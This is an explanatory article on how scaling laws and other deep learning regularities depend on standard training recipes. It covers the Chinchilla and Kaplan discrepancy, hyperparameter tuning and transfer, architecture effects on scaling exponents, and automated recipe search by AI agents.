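# Dependence of deep learning science on standard, human-chosen training recipes

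## What a training recipe is and what has been measured on it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds programs from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. The training recipe is everything people choose before training starts: the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the weights, the hyperparameters and their schedules, the loss function, and the data, including its filtering and order.

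Researchers have found regularities, which are patterns that recur across many trained networks. Some are quantitative, like the smooth curve along which a language model's errors shrink as the model grows. Others concern the kind of solution that training finds. For instance, networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Most of the networks behind these findings came from closely similar recipes. How much the regularities depend on that similarity is an open question, and it has become more pressing since AI systems began to search for recipes themselves.

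### The parts of a recipe

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. The task comes down to a loss, a number L(θ) that measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the data. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent, which works out the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

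θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Initialization is the random draw of the starting weights θ(0). Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so weights stay large only if fitting the data keeps enlarging them. A hyperparameter is any setting that people choose, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, unlike the parameters, which training adjusts.

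Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, is a good standard example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, give its recipe in full. The architecture is a decoder-only transformer: it reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. It has 80 layers. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The optimizer is AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, and applies weight decay separately. Rescaling the gradient before each update in this way goes by the name of preconditioning, and other optimizers do it differently. The learning rate peaked at 0.0001 and then fell to a tenth of that along a cosine curve timed to end with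 training. The data came to 1.4 trillion tokens, 55% of them from two filtered web collections, 30% from books and the rest from news, code and Wikipedia. (Data pruning, a stricter relative of filtering, discards examples according to a score, before or during training.)

Three years later, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) trained their own transformers for *(Mis)Fitting*, a study of scaling. They trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, another filtered web collection. They used Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, with a cosine schedule down to a tenth of the peak learning rate and feed-forward layers four times as wide as the rest of the network. Chinchilla has the same schedule and the same factor of four. Some components had changed, but the basic recipe was recognizably the same in much smaller models.

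The parts of a recipe also interact. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared AdamW with Adam, the AdamW model finished clearly better, but it pulled ahead only about 80% of the way through the cosine schedule, so anyone who had stopped the comparison halfway would have kept Adam.

Many settings of the weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and the recipe determines which one training reaches. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such solution rather than another. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the optimizer rather than from the loss or the architecture. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple functions first, or to learn only simple functions.

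### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that no amount of scale removes; for a language model it should equal the inherent unpredictability of text. A/N^a is the penalty for having a network of finite size, and B/D^b the penalty for training it for finitely many steps on a finite sample. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With Chinchilla's own size and data these numbers yield a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, hence a loss of roughly 1.94. All but a quarter of a point of that is floor.

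Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed compute budget C a larger model means less data. Training is compute-optimal when it splits the budget so that the loss is lowest. At that point a small shift of compute from data to size, or back, no longer helps, which happens when a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. The two penalties therefore shrink in step as the budget grows, and the best achievable loss is again a power law, which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write as

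L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(-g)

C0 is a reference budget chosen for convenience, and this A is a different constant from the one above. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the power g equals ab/(a+b), which is about 0.15 with the Chinchilla values.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, gives an earlier law with a compute exponent of only 0.052. At least part of that gap arises because the two laws use different formulas, and exponents are comparable only between fits of the same formula. The 2020 formula has no floor, so it describes the total loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms than the part above the floor.

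### Prefactors and exponents

The scaling exponent is the power in such a law and sets how fast loss falls as a resource grows. The prefactor is the constant that multiplies the power term. On a log-log plot of the reducible loss (the part above the floor), changing the prefactor moves the line up or down, while changing the exponent changes its slope.

The compute multiplier is how many times more compute a reference recipe needs to reach the same loss as a new one. Suppose two recipes have the same loss floor, and their reducible losses are C^-0.05 and C^-0.06, where C is compute in multiples of some base budget. To match the loss that the 0.06 recipe reaches with budget C, the 0.05 recipe needs a budget C' such that C'^-0.05 = C^-0.06, which gives C' = C^1.2. With the 0.05 recipe as the reference, the compute multiplier is therefore C'/C = C^0.2.

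| Budget C | Reducible loss, 0.05 recipe | Reducible loss, 0.06 recipe | Compute the 0.05 recipe needs to catch up | Compute multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10^6 | 10 |
| 10^10 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 10^12 | 100 |

Now suppose a new recipe keeps the exponent of 0.05 but has a prefactor 5% lower. The multiplier is then 0.95^-20, or about 2.8, at every budget. This is a large saving, but the saving from a better exponent grows with the budget.

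Telling a better exponent from a better prefactor takes a wide range of scales. In the example, the multiplier grows by a factor of only 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, so the two look much alike over a single order of magnitude when runs are noisy. According to Chen and colleagues, improvements to the prefactor are more common.

### Three ways a regularity can carry over

Somebody who changes the recipe and wants to keep using an old regularity may be relying on any of three things.

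- **The functional form holds.** Loss under the new recipe still follows the same kind of equation, but every constant in it needs a new fit, and that means a new series of training runs at several scales.
- **The exponent holds.** The slope is known already, and a few runs are enough to find the new prefactor.
- **The numerical value holds.** The old numbers work as they stand, and no new runs are necessary.

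People often say that a scaling law "generalizes" without saying whether they mean its formula, its exponents, or the amount of data it recommends. The distinction matters for diffusion language models, which recover a whole passage from a corrupted version instead of writing from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits these models with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and finds similar exponents. But it also finds that the best use of a given compute budget is 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla fit prescribes, with a correspondingly smaller model.

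Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web collection and on computer code. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on the web text and 0.53 on the code, against 0.49 on their main data with the same method. They concluded that their results do not depend on the dataset as long as training sees each example at most once. But under their formula that power is b/(a+b), where a and b are the exponents for model size and data, so it would stay the same if both doubled. The check therefore supports their rule for splitting a compute budget between model size and data, but it does not test whether loss falls equally fast on web text and on code.

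### The argument about automated search

Researchers rely on regularities because, although every weight in a network can be inspected, nobody can read off from the weights of a large model what it will do, and before training there are no trained weights to read. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, since the parts of the system interact in ways too tangled to follow. They consider mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, still a largely qualitative science. Hoffmann and colleagues used the regularities they had found to predict that the compute used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size with four times the data. They tested the prediction with a single training run, and the resulting model, Chinchilla, was better than Gopher. Predictions of how a model will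 behave, as opposed to how well it will score, also depend on regularities, though usually less tidy ones. Simon and colleagues add that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

The worry is that automated search for recipes could take this resource away. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. **Narrow sample.** Researchers measured the known regularities on a small family of similar recipes.
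2. **Dependence.** Some of these regularities depend on features that the family shares.
3. **Departure.** Automated search will arrive at recipes outside the family.
4. **Delay.** Nobody will re-measure the regularities on the new recipes before relying on them.

If all four are true, some predictions about future models will be based on measurements of a different kind of system, and nobody will know which predictions.

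The narrow range of training recipes studied is best documented for scaling laws. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which quantify a law. A majority study transformers. Only 13 trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Eleven of the 51 do not describe their training setup, so a reader cannot tell which recipe produced the results. The evidence is less clear for regularities other than scaling laws. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have appeared increasingly often as the field "converged on best practices", and they take this as good news for theory. A less encouraging explanation is that networks agree because their recipes have become more alike. Against this explanation, Simon and colleagues point out that convolutional networks (an older architecture for images) and transformers perform similarly on vision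 tasks. However, that similarity appears when compute, data and the rest of the training setup match, so it is evidence about changing one part of the recipe at a time.

Studying a narrow sample of recipes does no harm if the regularities don't depend on the recipe. If scaling exponents reflect the structure of human language, for example, any competent learner would show them, however strange its recipe. Dependence is therefore the most important premise, and it is also the most disputed. Simon and colleagues report that researchers often attribute the exponents to the data, that architecture and optimizer may matter as well, and that no existing framework can robustly predict an exponent in advance across realistic settings. Hoffmann and colleagues clearly thought exponents could change, because they called for future models and training approaches that would raise them. Chen and colleagues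 report architectures that do raise them, contrary to what they call the conventional wisdom that architecture affects only the constants. Even among ordinary transformers, the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws give different ways to divide a compute budget, largely because of differences in training details.

Recipe search means using algorithms or AI agents to propose, test and select training recipes. Earlier systems chose from options that people had written. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts these systems with agents that state ideas in ordinary language and test them by running code, which leaves the space of possible recipes unbounded. *OPTScientist* (2026), a paper on discovering new optimizers, describes unconstrained code search as prone to invalid programs and brittle behavior, and narrow search spaces as limited to local variants of known mechanisms.

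So far, agents have stayed fairly close to known training recipes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents run 1,197 trials on three small training tasks, with no human choosing or repairing proposals. The agents edited architecture, optimizer, schedule, loss and data handling, and improved all three starting recipes by combining known techniques. The researchers report that the agents proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original transformer. The set-up may partly explain this. According to *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), agentic systems report the best of many short trials against a published starting recipe, and a search that starts from a standard recipe has to change a fair amount before the result is no longer standard. The idea that agents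 will depart from standard recipes is therefore a forecast, based on their ability to edit every part of a recipe rather than on any unfamiliar recipe they have produced.

The case for delay rests on how slow and expensive measurement has been. Lourie and colleagues recall that the field took years to settle where in a transformer to put the normalization layers, which keep signals in the network at a steady size. They also cite evidence that experiments, rather than the final training run, make up most of the cost of developing a model. A scaling law appears only on the tuned frontier, the lowest losses reachable at each scale after a proper hyperparameter search, so every new recipe needs its own search.

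But the same work gives a reason to doubt the premise. Lourie and colleagues found that, with enough tuning, scaling laws appear in models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. On one task, the ten agents used by Ning and colleagues ran about 18 trials an hour, each with a ten-minute training budget on eight processors. A laboratory could use automated trials like these to re-measure old regularities as easily as to find a better recipe. Whether it would depends on incentives, because a search scored only on its final result does not reward re-measurement.

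## How tuning decides whether a scaling law appears

Scaling laws hold for the lowest loss that tuning can reach at each scale, but a training run yields that loss plus some excess that depends on the chosen hyperparameters. If the excess were the same fraction of the reducible loss at every scale, it would change the scaling law's prefactor but not its exponent. However, Lourie and colleagues found the excess hardest to avoid in the smallest models, which are the only ones most researchers can afford to train in large numbers.

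### Building a law from small models

Their experiment follows the usual steps for estimating a law, with far more tuning than usual.

1. Choose a ladder of model sizes. Theirs had seven rungs from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice the size of the last.
2. Tune every rung. They drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and trained over 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes. They also branched off a short learning-rate decay at eight points in each run, so that one run gave losses for eight amounts of data.
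3. Keep only the lowest loss for each pair of model size and data.
4. Fit the constants of the formula to those losses. For this step they used only the models from 4 million to 34 million parameters.
5. Extrapolate to larger models and compare. They used the 67 and 134 million models to settle details of the method and saved the 268 million model for a final test.

They then repeated the fit with less tuning. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Other refinements sharpened a law that was already recognizable. For instance, decaying the learning rate cut the squared error on the test model by 98%.

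Small models need so much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Bits per character is a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Four random tries would include at least one such configuration about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger.

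Lourie and colleagues trace this to the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions in hyperparameter space that noticeably affect the loss near its optimum. This number falls to one as models grow. Without noise between random seeds, the gap between the best of M random configurations and the true optimum shrinks as M^(-2/k), where k is the effective number. A gap that takes 100 runs to reach when k is 2 takes about 14 runs when k is 1 and about 860 when k is 3.

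The figure of 256 is specific to this search, in which learning rates alone spanned four orders of magnitude. Someone who already knows roughly which settings work well needs fewer trials. Researchers have that knowledge for transformers trained with AdamW but not for a new and unusual recipe, so giving both the same small number of trials favors the familiar one.

Tuning at small sizes takes modest compute. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of the size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Training 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes therefore takes about a third of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run.

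### How far a fitted law reaches

The well-tuned law extrapolated successfully from 34 million to 268 million parameters, a factor of eight, but became unreliable at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data and then diverged, because the predicted loss of a much larger model is mostly irreducible loss, and the losses of small models are too far above that value to determine it.

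The problem remains with larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analyzed the Chinchilla data and estimated the loss floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69, which shrinks the reducible part of Chinchilla's own predicted loss by about a third. The formula is also still being revised, and *Skaling* (2026) reports that an alternative law extrapolates with smaller errors on the same runs.

Tuning errors distort a forecast most when they affect the smallest or largest models used to fit the scaling law. If the irreducible loss is known, the law is a straight line on log-log axes, and Lourie and colleagues point out that the prediction is then a weighted sum of the measurements. For models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and a target of 268 million, their formula gives weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If careless tuning leaves the reducible loss of the smallest model 1% too high, the forecast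 for the target is 1.1% too low, which makes the larger model look better than it will be.

Their advice is to compare recipes near the sizes actually trained, and not to pick the one with the lowest extrapolated loss.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 under the Kaplan law and to the power of about 0.50 under the Chinchilla law. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much data under the Kaplan law, while both increase 3.2 times under the Chinchilla law. The Kaplan law helped set the size of GPT-3 and several of its successors, which were too large for their training data according to the Chinchilla law.

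Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested that idea in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the power of 0.88 that Kaplan found in 2020 before adjusting for batch size, and then corrected the set-up one part at a time.

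| Set-up | Power on OpenWebText2 | Power on RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Decay dropped; batch size, learning rate and averaging constant tuned | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the output layer, which turns the network's final state into a prediction over the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, so they underestimated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and roughly 90% for the smallest.

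Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its peak. Kaplan et al. used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than an entire efficient run for many of the small ones. Those models had to train past their best stopping point to finish warmup, so the best amount of data for small compute budgets seemed larger than it was.

The batch size caused a similar problem. It was half a million tokens for every model, which left small models only a few hundred updates. When Porian and colleagues shrank the batches, they also had to raise the constant that sets how long AdamW averages past squared gradients. Matching the learning-rate decay to the training budget had little effect, and the last row reaches the Chinchilla value without any decay, which is strong evidence against the original suspicion that decay was responsible.

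The researchers tuned their hyperparameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which might have biased their result towards Chinchilla's. They think this is unlikely, partly because the untuned settings had already favored small models trained on more data.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reproduced most of the discrepancy between the two laws without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used. Then they counted parameters as Kaplan did, leaving out the embedding layers that turn tokens into vectors. Embeddings make up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. In the simulation, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.74 to 0.78. Pearce and Song also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave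 a power of 0.74 with Kaplan's way of counting and 0.49 with all parameters counted. Tuning also mattered, since using one learning rate for all five models raised the power from 0.49 to 0.58.

The same exercise explains much of the gap between the two compute exponents, and the missing floor in the 2020 formula is only one cause. The Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, but the simulated losses gave 0.066 to 0.069 when fitted without a floor, using Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes. Pearce and Song quote 0.057 from the 2020 study.

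Lourie and colleagues report that the way of counting parameters makes little difference to whether a formula for the loss fits and extrapolates well. The formula did both with all six counts they tried. This does not contradict the count's effect on the split between size and data, because that split is more sensitive to such choices.

The best-known discrepancy between scaling exponents is therefore weak evidence that exponents depend on the recipe. Warmup length and batch size are part of the recipe, but they changed the result because they were poorly set for small models. The discrepancy nearly disappeared once each model size had suitable values.

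### Carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones

Laboratories cannot search hundreds of configurations of a very large model, so they tune small models and base the large model's settings on the results. Copying the settings unchanged is risky. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for simple image classifiers shifted by about a factor of ten as their width (the number of units per layer) grew from 256 to 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest.

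This happens because each unit adds up n weighted inputs, and random terms add up more slowly than coordinated ones. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows like the square root of n, which standard initialization corrects for. A gradient step moves all n weights in a coordinated direction, so the changes no longer cancel and the sum shifts by an amount that grows like n.

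Maximal update parametrization is a set of rules that compensates for this layer by layer. With Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers falls as 1/n, where n is the width, while that of the input layer stays fixed. The output layer's weights are initialized with variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n. In a transformer, attention scores are also divided by the dimension of the vectors they compare, instead of by its square root. A training step then changes each layer by about the same amount at any width, and the best base learning rate stays the same. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model and transferred this way beat the published results of GPT-3 at the same size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining.

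These rules depend on the recipe in several ways. The powers of n vary with the type of layer and the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, for example, the hidden layers' learning rate should not fall with width. The theory in *Tensor Programs V* covers growth in width, but the support for growth in depth, batch size or training time is experimental and comes only from transformers. Settings for weight decay and dropout do not transfer. A network that grows along another dimension needs its own derivation. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives rules for networks that process the frequency components of a signal and grow by handling more of them.

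An automated search that invents a new optimizer or layer type would therefore often go beyond the settings where transfer rules have any support. One fallback is to predict good settings from small models. Porian and colleagues fitted power laws to the best batch size and learning rate of their small models, and a 901-million-parameter model trained with the predicted values matched the expected loss curve. Larger models are also less sensitive to their settings, so roughly right values may be enough. But how sensitive they are seems to depend on the recipe as well. Lourie and colleagues found that good settings became much more common with size in transformers that normalize signals before each sublayer (pre-norm), but only slightly more common in those that normalize afterwards (post-norm).

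### Comparing two recipes

Uneven tuning can create an exponent difference out of nothing. Let g be the true exponent, and let s and t be the fractions by which the measured reducible loss exceeds the frontier at the small and the large end of the compute range. The exponent measured between those two ends is then

g + log((1 + s)/(1 + t)) / log(C_large/C_small)

If the true exponent is 0.05 and poor tuning raises the loss by 10% at the smallest compute budget but not at the largest, the measured exponent is 0.071 over a hundredfold range of compute and still 0.058 over a 100,000-fold range. Porian and colleagues saw this kind of distortion in real runs. Correcting the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to half a nat per token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) at their smallest budgets and barely changed it at the largest.

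Poor tuning can also shrink or erase a real improvement in the exponent. This happens when a new recipe runs on settings chosen for the old one, and those settings suit it less and less as the model grows. Chen and colleagues report that an exponent gain from what they call boundary operators vanished under borrowed hyperparameters. *Tensor Programs V* observes that a fair share of deep learning papers hold all hyperparameters fixed when they compare a new method with a baseline.

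To show that a change of recipe alters an exponent, researchers therefore need to tune each recipe separately at each size, and giving each the same number of trials may not be enough. When Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm with post-norm transformers, they tried about four times as many post-norm configurations at the two sizes used for fitting, because post-norm was harder to tune. They compared losses because loss tracks capability when the pretraining data is fixed, while scores on individual tasks often scale erratically. Pre-norm was better across the sizes they trained. Beyond those sizes, the result depended on whether the fits used a separate irreducible loss for each design, in which case post-norm appeared to overtake eventually, or a shared one, in which case pre-norm stayed ahead. They favored pre-norm because a scaling law is most trustworthy near the data it was fitted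 to, and because a design nobody can tune is worse in practice.

Researchers can check published exponents without more training by refitting the law to a random half of the configurations for each recipe. If this changes the exponents by as much as they differ between recipes, the search was too small to support the claim that the recipes have different exponents.

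## Whether architecture changes scaling exponents

For years most researchers believed that a better architecture lowers the prefactor of a scaling law but does not change its exponent. The evidence came mainly from experiments on how loss falls as training data grows.

### The older view and its exceptions

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was a standard language model before the transformer, and the recurrent highway network updates its memory in a quite different way. On training sets from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection, the loss of both networks fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent within 1% of 0.0656. Going from two layers to four made the LSTMs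 about 1.5% worse but did not change the exponent. Two speech recognizers with different designs also shared an exponent, 0.299. But exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35 across tasks, so the task seemed to matter far more than the network.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for machine translation in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They compared three networks of about 300 million parameters: a transformer with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, a hybrid with an LSTM decoder, and a decoder-only transformer. They trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs, and one exponent of about 0.25 fitted all three networks. With equal exponents, a network whose prefactor is 5% higher needs about 1.22 times as much data (1.05^4) to reach any given loss, as long as data, not model size, limits performance. Bansal and colleagues cautioned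 that very different architectures might not follow this pattern.

These are data exponents, and two architectures can share a data exponent without sharing a compute exponent. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grew as data to the power 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and 0.78 for four-layer ones. If compute is proportional to size times data, loss falls with compute exponents of 0.0656/1.69 = 0.0388 and 0.0656/1.78 = 0.0369, respectively. The difference is only 5%, and fitting error could explain much of it, but newer work claims exponent differences of about that size. In the translation study, Bansal and colleagues chose their hyperparameters for one transformer and matched the other networks to it as closely as possible, which can also hide a real difference in exponents.

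Some early results suggested that architecture does change scaling exponents. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss falls faster with model size in transformers than in LSTMs because transformers make better use of long contexts. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changes with scale. Two power laws with the same floor and the same exponent never cross, so this change suggests that the exponents differ, unless some architectures were better tuned at some sizes than at others. *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence* (Meir, Sardi and colleagues, 2022) found that the data exponent rose with the number of hidden layers on a much simpler task, recognizing handwritten digits after seeing each example once.

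### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured compute exponents directly. They were trying to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time, most turned out to save less than a factor of two. Rotary position encodings, a newer way of telling the network where each token stands, saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function saved 1.17. The savings did not even multiply. Four post-2017 changes should together have given a factor of 3.55, but the fitted curves of the old and new transformers were only a factor of 1.33 apart. (Individual training curves gave 2.7.)

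That left the possibility that some improvements save more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained three families of models at a range of sizes on the same web text:

| Family | Compute exponent |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 |
| Transformer without the four post-2017 changes | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both losses include an assumed floor of 1.9. The two transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as scale-invariant.

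They then extrapolated to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs (floating-point operations). At that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by the Kaplan law cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching to the Chinchilla law's split between model size and data gives another factor of 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total gain are calculated from their logarithms, and the first two make up 88%.

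The second factor is the compute saved by following the Chinchilla law instead of the Kaplan law, which is not an exponent change in the usual sense. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan law. As the compute budget increases, this waste first shrinks and then grows. They concede that nobody knows how many developers followed either law.

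The extrapolation to the 2023 budget is very long, reaching about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the largest runs used on the order of 10^17 FLOPs, and the fits start at 10^16. If the exponent gap between the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOPs, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The 88% is somewhat less sensitive to this change than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the log gain across this range. The assumed floor matters less, since refits with floors between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little.

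The short range also makes the exponents sensitive to tuning. Over a tenfold range of compute, the entire gap between 0.067 and 0.093 would appear if the LSTM's reducible loss were 6% too high at the largest compute but correct at the smallest. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each family, at eleven widths, but on runs with only 5% of the Chinchilla-recommended data. They found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might narrow the gap.

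Two features of the comparison may also have favored the transformer. Gradients in the LSTM reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend to as many as 128. And the LSTM had a single layer at every size, so it grew only in width, while the transformer grew in both width and depth. Using a single layer was reasonable, because a two-layer LSTM did worse and had a lower exponent.

Still, this is the best-supported case of an architecture changing an exponent. The gap is large. Kaplan and colleagues also found a gap in the same direction in language modeling, and Gundlach and colleagues report that Droppo and Elibol found one in speech. The numbers at 2023 budgets are much less certain than the direction of the gap.

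### Progress depends on the reference

When two recipes have different scaling exponents, the compute multiplier between them changes with the budget, so a measured rate of progress depends on which recipe is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with models that all use the same recipe, a transformer with a mixture of experts, and are trained on compute budgets that grow every year. A mixture of experts contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, so the model can have more parameters without a matching increase in compute per token.

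The series improves in compute efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary (dense) transformers. In this example nobody invents anything after the first year, so the whole 63% comes from using more compute. The same reconstruction that gives a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at 2023 budgets gives only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOPs. A developer with a small budget would have seen little of the progress that a large laboratory saw, even with access to every published idea.

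The factor of two is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues took it from a survey of published comparisons, most of which found that mixtures of experts had a training advantage of about twofold or less. But according to Chen and colleagues, the scaling laws that Krajewski and colleagues fitted in 2024 predict that the advantage over dense transformers grows as budgets increase, with further gains from choosing the size of the experts well. Part of the disagreement may depend on whether the number of experts is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues note that newer recipes also scale this number, and that these recipes might have scale-dependent gains even if the older ones did not. They ran no mixture-of-experts experiments. Whether mixtures of experts improve the exponent is therefore unresolved, although the question matters more for current practice than the comparison with LSTMs.

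### Boundary operators and model growth

In work from September 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for differences in scaling exponents among transformers. They divided the network's blocks (its repeated layers) into three roughly equal parts: a prelude that processes the input, a core that can run more than once, and a coda that produces the output. Their first change concerned the boundaries between these parts.

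A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and every block adds its result to that vector. In the usual pre-norm design the vector gets larger with depth, so each later block changes it by a smaller fraction. Some of the deepest blocks end up contributing very little. The boundary operator counteracts this with

BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + αe

where h is the running vector, e is the output of the prelude, and α is an adjustable weight. The operator first scales h back to a standard size, so that the next blocks can again change it substantially. Then it adds e, which reminds the later blocks of the input. It acts before each pass through the core and once more before the coda. It adds almost no compute and no blocks.

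The second change, model growth, makes the network deeper during training:

1. Start with a network that has two cores in a row, each with its own weights.
2. Train it for most of the run, roughly 70% of the tokens.
3. Copy both trained cores and insert the copies after the originals, so that there are now four.
4. Train all four for the rest of the run, letting the copies develop separately.

The largest model grew this way from 35 blocks to 53, and from 5 billion parameters to 7.4 billion. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first, so a network that is deep from the start uses compute on layers that don't help yet. Earlier work had also grown networks to save compute, but only at one or a few model sizes, too few to show whether the exponent changes.

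Chen and colleagues trained each design at seven or eight sizes, up to about 10^20 FLOPs, and determined how much more compute a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss.

| Change to a standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More blocks at the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two cores | 1.19 | 1.34 |
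| Boundary operator and growth from two cores to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

A flat row means a better prefactor, and a rising row suggests a better exponent. The last row combines several changes, but growth alone gives a factor of 1.09 at the small end and 1.16 at the large end, compared with the same two-core network without growth. Giving each core its own weights, instead of running one core twice, saved 8% of compute at the small end and 6% at the large end, so it improved the prefactor but not the exponent.

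To test the law beyond its range, Chen and colleagues trained the 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the predicted curve. The fitted curves give growth a multiplier of 1.8 at that budget and a projected 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs. With about one-twentieth of the compute, the model matched the score of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks. Most of that reduction in compute does not come from growth, because according to their curves, a standard transformer trained on the same modern data would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times the compute of the growing one.

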